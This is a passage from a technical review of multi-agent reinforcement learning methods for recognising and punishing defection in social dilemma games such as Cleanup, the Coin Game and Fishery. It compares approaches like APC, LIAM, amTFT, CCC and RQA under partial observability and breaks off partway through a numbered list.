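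Imperfect forecasts may explain one result that doesn't fit LASE's formula. In Cleanup, Kong and colleagues put a LASE agent together with one agent that always cleaned, one that always went for apples and one that acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest gifts to the cleaner, the next largest to the random agent and the smallest to the apple-picker. If it had forecast their behaviour perfectly, the cleaner and the apple-picker should have received nothing, because each behaved consistently.

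LASE forecasts the target's actions with a policy network trained on the observer's own actions and rewards. Only the part that estimates the target's view learns from the target's actions. If the observer seldom cleans, the forecast may always underestimate how often a constant cleaner will clean, so the cleaner keeps getting credit. In that case, LASE measures others partly against what the observer would have done, which separates cooperators from defectors better than the intended baseline of the target's own habits.

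Switching to the average action doesn't remove the influence of habits when harm is delayed, because $Q$ depends on what the agents will do next. In the Foraging example, the observer loses 18.9 points from the first forbidden harvest if nobody would otherwise have spoiled the berries. If another special agent would have harvested one 15 steps later anyway, the observer loses only 1.8 points, on the berry it picks in between. Once the berries are spoiled, another harvest causes no further loss. A value estimate would therefore flag a lone offender in a restrained group much more strongly than any single offender in a group where harvesting forbidden berries is routine.

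## What a local view hides

The niceness network needs the target's state and action at every step, but an observer with a partial view may not see what the target did. The observer may also lose reward without seeing the cause, or only after the target has left its view.

### Actions out of view

When an agent is out of view, APC's predictor receives −1 in place of that agent's action. This value is the same whether the agent is just past the edge of the window or on the far side of the map, and whether it is cleaning or stealing, so the network has to average over everything the hidden agents might be doing.

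If the target is out of view, the observer has no action to judge, so APC doesn't punish. This protects agents from fines based on guesswork, but it also lets them defect out of sight without being punished. In the two-player Coin Game, the rule prevents a fine even when red knows from its own loss that blue took a coin. Tang and colleagues set the fine in this game at 1.1, just above the 1 point a coin is worth. If blue can't tell when red is watching, red has to see more than 91% of the thefts for the expected fine to exceed the gain.

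Tang and colleagues tested their agents on boards no larger than 10 × 10 and don't report how far the agents could see, so it is unclear how often the limits of a local view mattered in their tests. They describe the training as decentralised, but their equation for training the policies uses the agents' joint observation.

The LSTM layer can fill some of the gaps by retaining earlier observations, such as where the coins were. If red saw green walking towards a red coin before green left the window, the network can use this to predict a loss. But it can't recover an event that left no trace in red's view. It also processes the game in order, so its score for blue's action at step 10 depends only on what red saw up to step 10. If red finds out at step 15 what happened, APC doesn't correct the earlier score.

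### Blaming the wrong agent

Suppose a red coin and a blue coin appear together half the time, just past the left edge of the red agent's view. The green agent is next to them, also hidden from red, and always takes the red coin, which makes red lose 2 points. Red can see the blue agent, and blue can see the coins. Blue never takes red coins. It moves left 80% of the time when the coins are there, to get the blue one, and 20% of the time when they aren't.

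Red then loses 2 points with probability 0.8 when blue moves left and 0.2 when blue makes any of its other three moves. Red's average reward is −1.6 in the first case and −0.4 in the second. With $\beta = 1$, the formula for the predictor's ideal output gives

$$\sigma(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6} + 3e^{0.4}} = \frac{4.95}{9.43} \approx 0.53,$$

and about 0.16 for each of the other moves. The threshold is 0.25, so red flags blue for moving left, and because "left" has the highest probability, the fine gets full weight. Red pays to punish blue for collecting blue coins, while green is out of range and pays nothing. Blue can avoid the fines only by giving up its own coins, and this wouldn't reduce red's losses at all.

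More data wouldn't help, because red really does lose more often when blue moves left. The mistake is to treat this correlation as an effect of blue's move. It is a case of confounding, because the coins influence both blue's move and green's theft, and red can't see the coins. To measure harm, red needs to know what would happen if blue moved left regardless of whether the coins were there. Green would still take a red coin half the time, so red's average reward would be −1 for every move blue could make. All four moves would then get a probability of 0.25, and red wouldn't flag any of them.

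Switching to a value estimate doesn't solve this, since a $Q$ learned from the same records contains the same false association. Importance weights based on how often blue moves left overall don't solve it either, because they change how much each move counts in training but not how often a theft coincides with that move.

If red could see green, the predictor would have green's action as an input, and blue's move would then make no difference to the expected reward. Seeing the coins would also be enough, because red loses 2 points if they are there and nothing if they aren't, whatever blue does. A third fix is to have blue move at random while the agents collect training data, so that its moves are uncorrelated with the coins. If APC's training data came from random play, as seems plausible, its predictor would avoid this particular error.

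Importance weights can also work if they use blue's probabilities given what *blue* sees. Each move left then counts $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times when the coins are there and $1/0.2 = 5$ times when they aren't, which brings the average reward for "left" back to −1. But red would have to know blue's view and policy to calculate these weights.

Hidden agents can also make a defector look harmless, for example by clearing a snow pile whenever the visible target fails to.

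### Harm that arrives after the target has left

In Harvest, a blue agent might pick the last apples in a patch while a red agent is elsewhere. Red loses nothing until it returns and finds the patch empty. By then, blue may be gone and a green agent may be standing there. APC's one-step predictor can't connect the loss to blue, even if red saw blue pick the apples.

Red could use a value estimate to connect its lost reward to blue's action if it was watching, because its forecast of its own reward would fall as soon as blue picked the last apple. If red wasn't watching, the forecast would fall only when red found the empty patch, and the drop would coincide with green's actions instead.

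Forecasts from a partial view can also be badly wrong. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, studied agents that receive each other's observations and actions during training, but not each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and estimates how well the others are doing by applying that model to what they saw and did. In one version, the agents dislike unequal outcomes and forecast how well each of the others will do next by applying their own value network to that agent's latest observation. The forecast keeps them from treating an agent that cleans as badly off when apples are about to grow for it.

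This version worked well in Cleanup when the agents could see the whole map, with five agents collecting 1,353 apples per episode. With a 15 × 15 window on a 25 × 18 map, agents without memory collected none, and agents with memory collected about 400. The estimates of immediate reward still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. The forecasts caused the collapse. Without them, the agents collected 111 apples. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents the true rewards, the agents collected 573 apples without forecasts and none with them.

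Mohamed and colleagues think the value network hasn't learned to judge the part of the map shown in the other agent's window from that position, so the agents react to inequality that doesn't exist. They estimated other agents' welfare rather than harm to the observer, but a harm measure based on value estimates relies on the same kind of forecast. For an observer with a small window, immediate reward may be the more reliable signal, even though it misses delayed harm.

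### Reconstructing what the other agent saw and did

In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) trained a network to infer another agent's view and actions from the observer's own history. Their method, Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM), has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a recurrent network that condenses the observer's observations and past actions into a vector $z_t$. From this vector, the decoder tries to reconstruct what the target observes and does at the same step. Both parts learn by minimising

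$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big[\big(\hat o^j(z_t) - o^j_t\big)^2 - \log \hat\pi^j(a^j_t \mid z_t)\Big], \qquad z_t = f\big(o^i_{1:t},\, a^i_{1:t-1}\big),$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode. The first term is the error in the reconstructed observation, and the second is large when the decoder gives the target's actual action a low probability. The observer's policy receives $z_t$ along with its current observation.

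LIAM uses the target's real observations and actions only during training, as the correct answers the decoder learns to predict. Afterwards, the observer drops the decoder and needs only its own history. But the method still requires records of the target's side of many games, which strictly decentralised training doesn't allow. An observer could instead learn from only the moments when the target was visible, but an agent that mostly defects out of sight would then look more cooperative than it is.

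A predictor trained on reward alone doesn't need the target's records, and it learns about harm, which LIAM's training objective doesn't measure. The two approaches could be combined, though Tang and colleagues didn't try this. In the example with the hidden thief, suppose red's predictor had green's recorded actions during training instead of −1. It would learn that the loss depends on green's move and not on blue's. In later games red would have to guess what green was doing, but no guess would make blue look harmful.

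#### Tests of LIAM

Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in a cooperative, a competitive and a mixed game. In each episode, the observer met agents following one of ten fixed policies. The mixed game was level-based foraging, in which two agents collect food on a 20 × 20 grid and may need to cooperate to pick some of it up. The observer could see only four squares in each direction. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of a version with access to the other agents' real observations and actions than to those of an agent with memory but no explicit model.

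In the cooperative game, each agent has to reach the landmark of its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. The observer sends messages and watches how its partner reacts. In one episode, the observer headed for the blue landmark, then corrected course to the red one after about ten steps. On average, LIAM could identify the observer's colour and the partner's action more than 90% of the time after ten steps. An agent can therefore sometimes infer a fact it can't see from the behaviour of another agent that can. A variant that learned to reconstruct only the observer's own observations and actions earned the lowest returns of the variants tested in this game, so the partner's records were important for training.

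LIAM predicted actions less accurately in the foraging and competitive games, where the observer couldn't always see the other agents. If another agent's actions don't affect what the observer sees, LIAM can only learn an average over that agent's possible behaviours. Papoudakis and colleagues leave two harder cases to later work: agents that learn at the same time as the observer, and agents that try to deceive the observer's model. Both could easily come up in a mixed-motive game.

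#### Later methods

*TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) replaced LIAM's recurrent encoder with a transformer and added the observer's past rewards to its input. Those rewards could help detect defection, since a sudden loss may be the only sign of a hidden thief. TransAM's returns were similar to LIAM's across four games, though it modelled the other agent poorly in level-based foraging. Two other methods predicted actions more accurately than LIAM but got considerably lower returns. So accurate predictions of another agent's actions don't guarantee good decisions, and they may be a poor indicator of how useful a method would be for detecting defection.

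*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) combines reconstruction with learning from reward. It trains four encoders to predict the other agents' actions, their observations, the future state and the observer's own future rewards. The observer learns how to weight the four alongside its policy. In some games, the reward encoder gave the policy more useful information than encoders that predicted actions or future states. The reward encoder needs no records from other agents, and because it adds up rewards over many steps, it can reflect delayed harm. But an expected loss doesn't identify the agent responsible.

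How much a model of another agent helps also depends on what the observer can see without it. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) paired agents whose goals might or might not overlap. They added a component, much like LIAM's, that predicts the teammate's actions. It helped more when the agent could observe less about the teammate's goals.

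### When inferring an opponent's goal helps

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, varied the observer's field of view. In their games, two agents compete for five or seven pieces of food on an 11 × 11 grid. Each piece is worth 1 point, which the agents split equally if they reach it together. An agent can see up to either 2 or 5 squares away, but not through walls.

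Petran and Edelkamp's opponent model is a transformer that reads up to 50 past observations and produces a map of where the opponent is probably going. The learner's value network receives this map as an extra layer of its input. To train the model, they labelled each step of finished games with the place where the opponent next collected food. The labels came from the full game state, so training the model, like training LIAM, requires information that the observer doesn't have. They also trained the model before the learner started, because otherwise the early maps were close to noise and the learner came to ignore them permanently.

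The learner with the opponent model was compared with a plain learner that had the same value network but no map. Each trained against an opponent that goes for the nearest food, with three runs per setting. When the learners updated their value estimates from one reward at a time, the plain learner had at least one run that failed badly in three of the four settings. With the wider view on the game map where food was sparse, all three of its runs ended with 37–46% of an equal share of the food. The learner with the opponent model never collapsed. Updating from three rewards at a time made the plain learner much more stable, but on the sparse game map it still got 77–88% of an equal share, compared with 95% or more for the learner with the model.

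Petran and Edelkamp then blanked the map after training to see whether the learner was using it. The table gives the learner's advantage over the plain learner on the sparse map, in pieces of food per game.

| Squares visible | Rewards per update | Advantage with the map | Advantage with a blank map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| 5 | 3 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.71 (without one collapsed plain run) | +0.28 |
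| 5 | 1 | +1.50 | +0.84 |

With three-reward updates, the advantage disappeared without the map, so the learner was evidently relying on it during play. With one-reward updates, part of the advantage survived, which suggests that the model had also made training more stable. However, a network trained with a map may do badly on a blank one simply because it never saw one in training. The map also summarises past observations that the plain learner doesn't get, so the benefit could come partly from memory rather than from inferring the opponent's goal.

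The learner depended on the map more when it could see less. With three-reward updates, it collected 1.10 fewer pieces of food with the map blanked when it could see 2 squares, and 0.48 fewer when it could see 5. A running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, which is a simpler aid, could replace much of the model when visibility was good. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both learners this estimate, the opponent model's advantage, averaged over both kinds of update, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 with the wider view, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 with the narrow one.

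The model's advantage also depended on the type of opponent. With three-reward updates, the model gave almost no advantage against an opponent that tracked the learner and tried to reach the learner's food first. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's goal depends on the learner, which already knows where it is going. Something similar may hold for retaliation in a mixed-motive game, where the observer can often predict the target's response from how it treated the target earlier.

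These constant-sum games are only analogous to mixed-motive games. Every piece of food the opponent gets is one the learner can't have, so knowing where the opponent is going is nearly the same as knowing what harm it will do. In Cleanup, a mixed-motive game, an observer might correctly infer where two agents were heading and still not know which was free-riding, since the one heading for the apples may have just finished cleaning.

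## From single actions to a judgement of the other agent

A single action, such as heading for the apples in Cleanup, rarely shows whether an agent is free-riding, so the observer has to combine what it has seen over time. APC does this by tracking how often the other agent has defected recently, and the imitators in Eccles and colleagues' experiments add up niceness scores, giving older scores less weight.

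### Why one flag is weak evidence

Suppose a predictor flags 5% of a cooperative agent's steps, because of errors or accidental defections. It flags 30% of a selfish agent's steps, since even a selfish agent isn't always next to a coin it can steal. Suppose also that one in ten of the agents red meets is selfish. If the predictor flags the first step that red sees blue take, the probability that blue is selfish is

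$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.4.$$

Blue is still more likely to be a cooperator. Two flags in a row raise the probability that blue is selfish to 0.8, and three raise it to 0.96. Each step without a flag multiplies the odds that blue is selfish by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. If blue takes ten steps without a flag and the predictor flags the eleventh, the probability is 0.03.

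This calculation treats the errors as independent, but often they aren't. Pooling evidence averages out accidents and random errors but makes a systematic error worse. In the earlier example with the hidden thief, the predictor flags blue every time blue moves left to get its own coin. These flags all come from the same mistake, so red would grow more and more certain of something false.

### Learning to recognise a cooperative policy

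Wang and colleagues train a network to estimate how cooperative a policy is from a stretch of play. To get labelled examples, they train both cooperative and defecting policies themselves. In Fruit Gathering, their version of Leibo and colleagues' Gathering, the two agents learn separately. Agents trained only on their own reward become defectors, and agents that also receive half of the other's reward become cooperators. In Apple-Pear, a single learner controls both agents and maximises a weighted sum of their rewards. Equal weights produce cooperative policies, while weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make the agent with the larger weight a defector.

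Making the labels therefore requires both agents' rewards and control over how both train. Wang and colleagues make the labels before the agent meets any real partner, and the finished detector needs only images of the game. But an observer that learns only from its own experience couldn't make such labels, because it never finds out which policy produced the behaviour it saw.

The detector takes a sequence of images as input. Convolutional layers process each image, LSTM layers combine the results, and the network outputs the probability that the agent is following the cooperative policy. Another branch of the network reconstructs the images, which improves the features both branches use. The training examples come only from fully cooperative and fully defecting policies.

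Wang and colleagues tested the detector on mixtures of the two policies, from 0% to 100% cooperative in steps of 10 percentage points. They used sequences of 3 to 8 images in Apple-Pear and 40 to 70 in Fruit Gathering. In both games, the detector's output rose almost linearly with the true proportion of cooperation, although the network had never seen a mixture labelled as such. The exact line depends on the observer's own policy, so the observer needs a separate conversion for each policy it plays. Fruit Gathering probably needs longer sequences because the main sign of defection there is how often an agent fires its beam, which is hard to estimate from a few steps.

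A single reading can still mislead, either because the detector is wrong or because the partner acts partly at random. The observer therefore moves its own degree of cooperation $c$ only part of the way towards the detected degree $\hat c$:

$$c_t = (1-\eta)\,c_{t-1} + \eta\, \hat c_t.$$

In Fruit Gathering, $\eta$ was 0.02, so a change in the partner's behaviour took about 34 steps to have half its effect. In Apple-Pear, $\eta$ was 1, so there was no smoothing.

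Finally, the observer adds a small amount to $c$, so that it plays slightly more cooperatively than its partner seems to. Without this, two agents that both started out defecting could match each other's defection forever. With an addition of 0.1 and perfect detection, both would move to 0.1, then 0.2, and cooperate fully after ten updates. Against a partner that always defects, an unsmoothed agent would never get past 0.1, so it would lose little by being generous. In the experiments, pairs that began as defectors reached full cooperation in both games. This took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear, where even a selfish agent looks fairly cooperative because it picks up its favourite fruit when that fruit is nearby.

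Wang and colleagues also paired the agent with partners that switched between cooperating and defecting. The agent earned more than one that always cooperated, and the pair earned more in total than when the agent always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly. The agent needs several episodes to recognise a change, and by the time it responds, the partner may have changed again. A partner that learned how long this takes could defect for just that long and then go back to cooperating.

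The detector also recognises only the kind of defection in its training data. In Fruit Gathering, an agent could take every apple before its rival gets there without ever firing its beam. A detector that relies on beams would probably rate that agent as cooperative.

### An account of what the partner gains

The method by Lerer and Peysakhovich that did so well in the Coin Game, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), adds up how much the partner has gained by not cooperating. The agent has a cooperative and a selfish policy for each player, trained in advance. At each step, it compares what the partner did with what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place:

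$$D_t = Q^j_{CC}(s_t, a^j_t) - Q^j_{CC}\big(s_t, \pi^C_j(s_t)\big).$$

Here $Q^j_{CC}$ is the *partner's* expected return if both agents cooperate from the next step onwards. The agent adds each $D_t$ to a running total and cooperates while the total stays below a threshold. When the total crosses the threshold, the agent plays its selfish policy for $k$ steps, with $k$ just large enough that the partner loses more than it gained. The agent then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

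To find $D_t$, the agent simulates many copies of the game. Half start with the partner's actual move and half with the cooperative one, and both agents cooperate in all of them afterwards. $D_t$ is the difference in the partner's average total reward between the two halves.

If blue takes a red coin, its balance rises by about 1 point. If it takes an odd route to a blue coin without losing points, the balance hardly changes. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this with a rule called Grim, which defects forever once the partner makes any move that the cooperative policy wouldn't have made. Two Grim agents scored 2 points each in the Coin Game, as badly as two selfish agents, while two amTFT agents scored 63. Policies trained separately differ in many harmless ways, and an observer that compares actions instead of their consequences often mistakes these differences for defection.

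The balance measures the partner's gain, whereas APC and the niceness network measure the observer's loss. In the Coin Game, a theft produces both. But if blue could destroy red coins without earning anything, amTFT would add nothing to the balance.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a guarantee for amTFT when values are exact and there is no noise. Suppose in every state, the partner would lose more from lasting mutual defection than it could gain from a single deviation, after adjusting for the discount factor. Suppose also that mutual defection is stable even when it lasts only a limited time. Then even a partner that knows everything about the game does best by cooperating whenever the amTFT agent cooperates.

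The method worked even though its estimates are noisy in practice. Against a selfish agent in the Coin Game, amTFT scored 16 points less than a second selfish agent would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less. A partner facing amTFT scored 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich also found that a new selfish learner learned to cooperate when trained against a fixed amTFT agent, but learned to steal when trained against a fixed cooperator.

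However, the method requires the observer to see the full state and the partner's action, and to know the partner's rewards. It also requires a simulator or a very accurate $Q$. An error of only 0.01 per step would add up to 5 points over 500 steps, as much as the partner would gain from five thefts. Learning $Q$ from cooperative play alone doesn't work well, because cooperators never take each other's coins, so their play contains no examples from which to learn the value of a theft. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a training stage in which one agent mixed cooperative, selfish and random moves, and even then simulation worked better.

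amTFT returns to cooperation after every punishment, so a partner that never stops defecting can exploit it again each time. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment longer than the last.

### Judging the partner by the observer's own income

Peysakhovich and Lerer also proposed a rule that doesn't require observing the partner's actions. In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (2017), they test it in a game called Fishery. Two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature fish is worth 3, so an agent that catches a young fish gains 1 point and deprives its partner of a possible 3. An agent never sees its partner fishing, but it notices when few mature fish arrive.

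Their rule, consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), compares the agent's average reward so far with a threshold

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's average reward per step when both agents cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates and the other agent defects, and $\alpha$ sets how lenient the rule is. The agent plays its cooperative policy if its average reward so far is above the threshold, and its selfish policy otherwise. Suppose red would average 1 point per step by cooperating with a cooperator and 0 by cooperating with a defector. With $\alpha = 0.05$, red cooperates as long as it has averaged more than 0.95 points per step.

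The guarantee concerns only the long run, and it assumes that the average rewards for any pair of policies don't depend on where the game starts. If the partner always cooperates, both agents' average rewards approach the level for mutual cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the CCC agent below the threshold in the long run, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. But the rule never punishes a partner that keeps red's average reward at 0.96, for instance by defecting in 4% of steps.

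Averaging over the whole past also makes the agent slow to react after a long period of cooperation. In the same example, if blue cooperates for 1,000 steps and then defects at every step, red's average takes 53 steps to fall to 0.95, or 527 steps if blue cooperated for 10,000. The agent can be slow to forgive for the same reason, although its partner can speed this up by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

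For games of limited length, CCC uses a separate threshold for each step, computed from simulated games. In one Fishery example, the threshold is slightly below the total reward that 90% of games between cooperators exceed at that step, so fewer than one in ten cooperative games would trigger defection at any one step. With a higher threshold, agents would detect defectors sooner but punish more cooperators. In tests, CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

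#### When the harm depends on luck

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the pair does best if nobody scores. In a risky variant, the other player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The expected loss is the same, but after a defector has scored five times, there is still a 59% chance that its partner has lost nothing.

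The table compares the two methods in games of fixed length. "Loss to a defector" is how much less the agent scores against a defector than another defector would. "Reward for cooperating" is how much more the agent's partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting.

| Game | Method | Score with a copy of itself | Loss to a defector | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | CCC | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
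| | amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| | amTFT | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In the ordinary game, CCC did slightly better than amTFT on all three measures, with much less computation. In the risky game, a partner did better by defecting against CCC than by cooperating, because a CCC agent has to wait for the consequences of a move and 1,000 steps weren't enough. The amTFT agent was largely unaffected because it judges a move by its expected consequences.

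The same weakness can lead CCC to punish an innocent partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of someone who divides money by choosing one of two dice to roll. The first die usually gives an even split and the second usually doesn't. If the person picks the first die but bad luck produces an uneven split, CCC treats them as a defector, whereas the verdict of a rule like amTFT's depends on which die they picked.

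In Fishery, only one other agent could be responsible for a poor catch. With three or more agents on the lake, red could infer from a low average that somebody was overfishing but not who, and CCC would withdraw cooperation from everyone. CCC is also not fully decentralised. The agent uses only its own reward while playing, but Peysakhovich and Lerer train the cooperative policies on both players' rewards and calculate the thresholds by simulating known policies for both sides.

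### A running sum of shortfalls

A partner of a CCC agent can build up credit by cooperating and spend it later. Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), the method by Morri and colleagues, limits this by using a running sum that can't fall below zero:

$$G_t = \max\{0,\; G_{t-1} + \delta_t\}.$$

Engineers have used sums of this kind, known as CUSUM statistics, since the 1950s to notice when a production process has gone wrong. In RQA, $\delta_t$ is how much less the partner's action is worth to the observer than the action of a partner that follows the observer's own cooperative policy $\pi^C_i$:

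$$\delta_t = \sum_{a} \pi^C_i(a \mid s_t)\, Q^C_i(s_t, a^i_t, a) - Q^C_i(s_t, a^i_t, a^j_t).$$

When $G$ exceeds a threshold, the observer switches to a defecting policy for a fixed number of steps, resets $G$ to zero and then cooperates again.

$Q^C_i$ combines the observer's ordinary action value with an estimate of how well the partner is doing, which makes the observer cooperative. The observer can't see the partner's rewards, so it makes this estimate by applying its own $Q$ from the partner's position. Morri and colleagues base the estimate on the partner's *predicted* action instead of the action the partner took, so it is the same in both terms of $\delta_t$ and cancels out. The sum therefore measures only harm to the observer, even though the policy it protects also takes the partner's welfare into account.

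#### The Coin Game with this baseline

Morri and colleagues didn't test RQA on the Coin Game, but their baseline is easy to apply to the case where blue has four moves and one takes a red coin. Here we count only the immediate reward, and red views the board from blue's side with the coin colours swapped. If red's cooperative policy would never take the other agent's coin, the baseline is 0, so each theft adds 2 to the sum and leaving the coin adds nothing. The baseline doesn't depend on blue's habits, so thefts still count when blue steals every time, whereas the niceness network could miss them because they are consistent.

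A cooperative policy usually keeps a little randomness. Suppose red's own policy would take the coin with probability $\varepsilon$ and blue takes it with probability $q$. A theft now adds $2 - 2\varepsilon$, leaving the coin subtracts $2\varepsilon$, and the average change per opportunity is

$$q(2 - 2\varepsilon) - (1-q)\,2\varepsilon = 2(q - \varepsilon).$$

The sum tends to grow only if blue steals more often than red would in its place, which is a fairly natural standard. If the baseline were the average over all four moves, the average change would be $2q - 0.5$, and blue could take up to a quarter of the red coins within its reach without the sum tending to grow.

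At $\varepsilon = 0$, old thefts count as much as recent ones. With a threshold of 10, the sixth theft triggers punishment even if all six were accidents hundreds of steps apart. A small positive $\varepsilon$, or a small allowance subtracted from each $\delta_t$, makes the effect of isolated accidents shrink over time.

This baseline also has a drawback, because it assumes that a cooperative blue ought to do what red would do in blue's position. Morri and colleagues require both agents to have the same actions and the same kind of game, though not the same payoffs. In Foraging, an ordinary agent's policy doesn't cover harvesting forbidden berries, so it can't be used to judge a special agent that harvests them.

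#### How high to set the threshold

Even when blue behaves exactly as red's policy would, errors in red's estimates and blue's own randomness push the sum up and down. Suppose each step changes it by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let $m_k$ be the average number of further steps until the sum reaches a threshold $n$ from its current value $k$. Then $m_n = 0$ and

$$m_k = 1 + \tfrac12 m_{k-1} + \tfrac12 m_{k+1}, \qquad m_0 = 1 + \tfrac12 m_0 + \tfrac12 m_1,$$

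where the second equation reflects the floor at zero. The solution is $m_k = n(n+1) - k(k+1)$, so starting from zero it takes $n(n+1)$ steps on average. A threshold of 10 gives a false alarm after 110 steps, and a threshold of 20 gives one after 420. (RQA's rule requires the sum to exceed the threshold, which makes these 132 and 462.) If a defector costs red 1 point at every step, the sum reaches the two thresholds after 10 and 20 steps. Doubling the threshold therefore doubles the time a defector has before punishment and nearly quadruples the time between false alarms.

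The result is very sensitive to the assumption that the errors average out to zero. The second and fourth rows of the table come from the same kind of calculation, with upward steps 60% of the time in the second row and 40% in the fourth.

| Average change per step | Steps to reach 10 | Steps to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady defector: +1 | 10 | 20 |
| Cooperator, errors lean upwards: +0.2 | 40 | 90 |
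| Cooperator, errors average out: 0 | 110 | 420 |
| Cooperator, errors lean downwards: −0.2 | 800 | about 50,000 |

If red slightly overestimates how well a cooperator should treat it, red punishes a cooperator every 40 steps, and doubling the threshold barely helps. If red slightly underestimates this, false alarms nearly vanish. So subtracting a small allowance from each $\delta_t$ probably works better than raising the threshold. With an allowance of 0.2, red would catch the steady defector after 13 or 25 steps instead of 10 or 20. But a partner whose average harm stays below the allowance can continue almost indefinitely without being caught. Morri and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the length of punishment they used, so one can't tell how prone their agents were to false alarms or how quickly they caught defectors.

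#### Results against ordinary learners

In three repeated games with simple payoff tables, Morri and colleagues paired an RQA agent with an agent trained by PPO, a standard learning method whose agents ended up defecting when they played each other. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players receive that number. Otherwise, the lower bidder receives the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder receives the lower number minus 2.

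An RQA agent that always cooperated did badly, earning 0.7 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma while the PPO agent earned 3.7. With the switching rule, the pair came close to the best possible total in most cases.

| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO agents | PPO with a pre-trained RQA agent | PPO with an RQA agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
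| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The last column is the most impressive, because the RQA agent had to learn what cooperation was while teaching it to a selfish partner. The improvement in the Traveler's Dilemma is less certain, since the results varied a lot between runs. But the payoff table in these games shows directly how much each action reduces the observer's payoff, so the games test whether the agent can use a running sum to decide when to punish, and hardly test whether it can recognise harm.

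Cleanup-Lite makes recognition harder. Two agents share a 4 × 5 grid with apples at one end and a river that fills with dirt towards the other. Either agent can zap the other out of play for five rounds. The total reward averaged 16 when a PPO agent played with the switching agent, 18 when it played with an RQA agent that always cooperated, and 14 when it played with another PPO agent. The first two ranges overlap over five runs (16 ± 2 and 18 ± 5), so switching may be no worse than always cooperating, but there is no sign that it helped.

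The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 31,000 for the steady cooperator. Its partner removed somewhat more dirt, 189 units instead of 160, but an agent that has just been zapped can't clean. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching helps less when the agents' main problem is dividing up the work than when it is exploitation. The group may also do best if one agent cleans and the other only picks apples, so it is unclear what the running sum should count as a shortfall.

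All of these games have two players, and both see the full state. Morri and colleagues chose two players partly because a defection then has only one possible source. In a larger group, red would need a separate sum for each agent, and could mistakenly add a theft by a hidden green agent to blue's sum.

### Beliefs about types and goals

An observer can also keep explicit probabilities for the other agent's type. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) give agents in Stag Hunt one belief about whether the partner's policy is cooperative and another about what the partner believes of them. An agent loses reward, as a "guilt" penalty, when it thinks it has let its partner down. Agents with both beliefs learned to cooperate from less favourable starting points than agents that had the penalty but didn't update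 what they thought the partner believed. However, the agents find out after each game whether the partner's policy was cooperative, which an observer with only a local view would have to infer.

Huang and colleagues' hierarchical method infers goals instead. It keeps a probability for each goal another agent might have, updates these probabilities during and between games, and uses them to plan its own moves. This could help the observer recognise early that a hunter is going for a hare. But the observer would still have to work out what harm that goal would cause, as it would with a predicted action.

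### Cooperation without a separate judgement

In all the methods so far, the designer decides what the agent adds up or holds beliefs about. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, leave this to the agent's network. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds and choose each move with a recurrent network that has processed the whole game so far. No part of the network is labelled as a judgement of the partner, so if the agent works out what kind of partner it has, the result is somewhere in the network's memory.

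Each agent plays half its training games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed partners. A fixed partner has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents don't know which kind of partner they have, so to do well they have to work it out from their partner's behaviour and adjust within the game.

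Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, using either of two learning methods. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up in two ways. In one test, they told the agents at the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a fixed partner, and gave them the fixed partner's probabilities. In the other, they removed the fixed partners. Both times, the learning agents ended up defecting against each other. (For one of the learning methods, removing the fixed partners also meant changing the data used for pre-training, so that test changed more than one thing.)

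It seems odd that agents with better information about their partners should cooperate less. Weis and colleagues explain it in three steps, each with its own experiment:

1. Training against many fixed partners produces an agent that identifies its partner during the game and moves towards the best reply.
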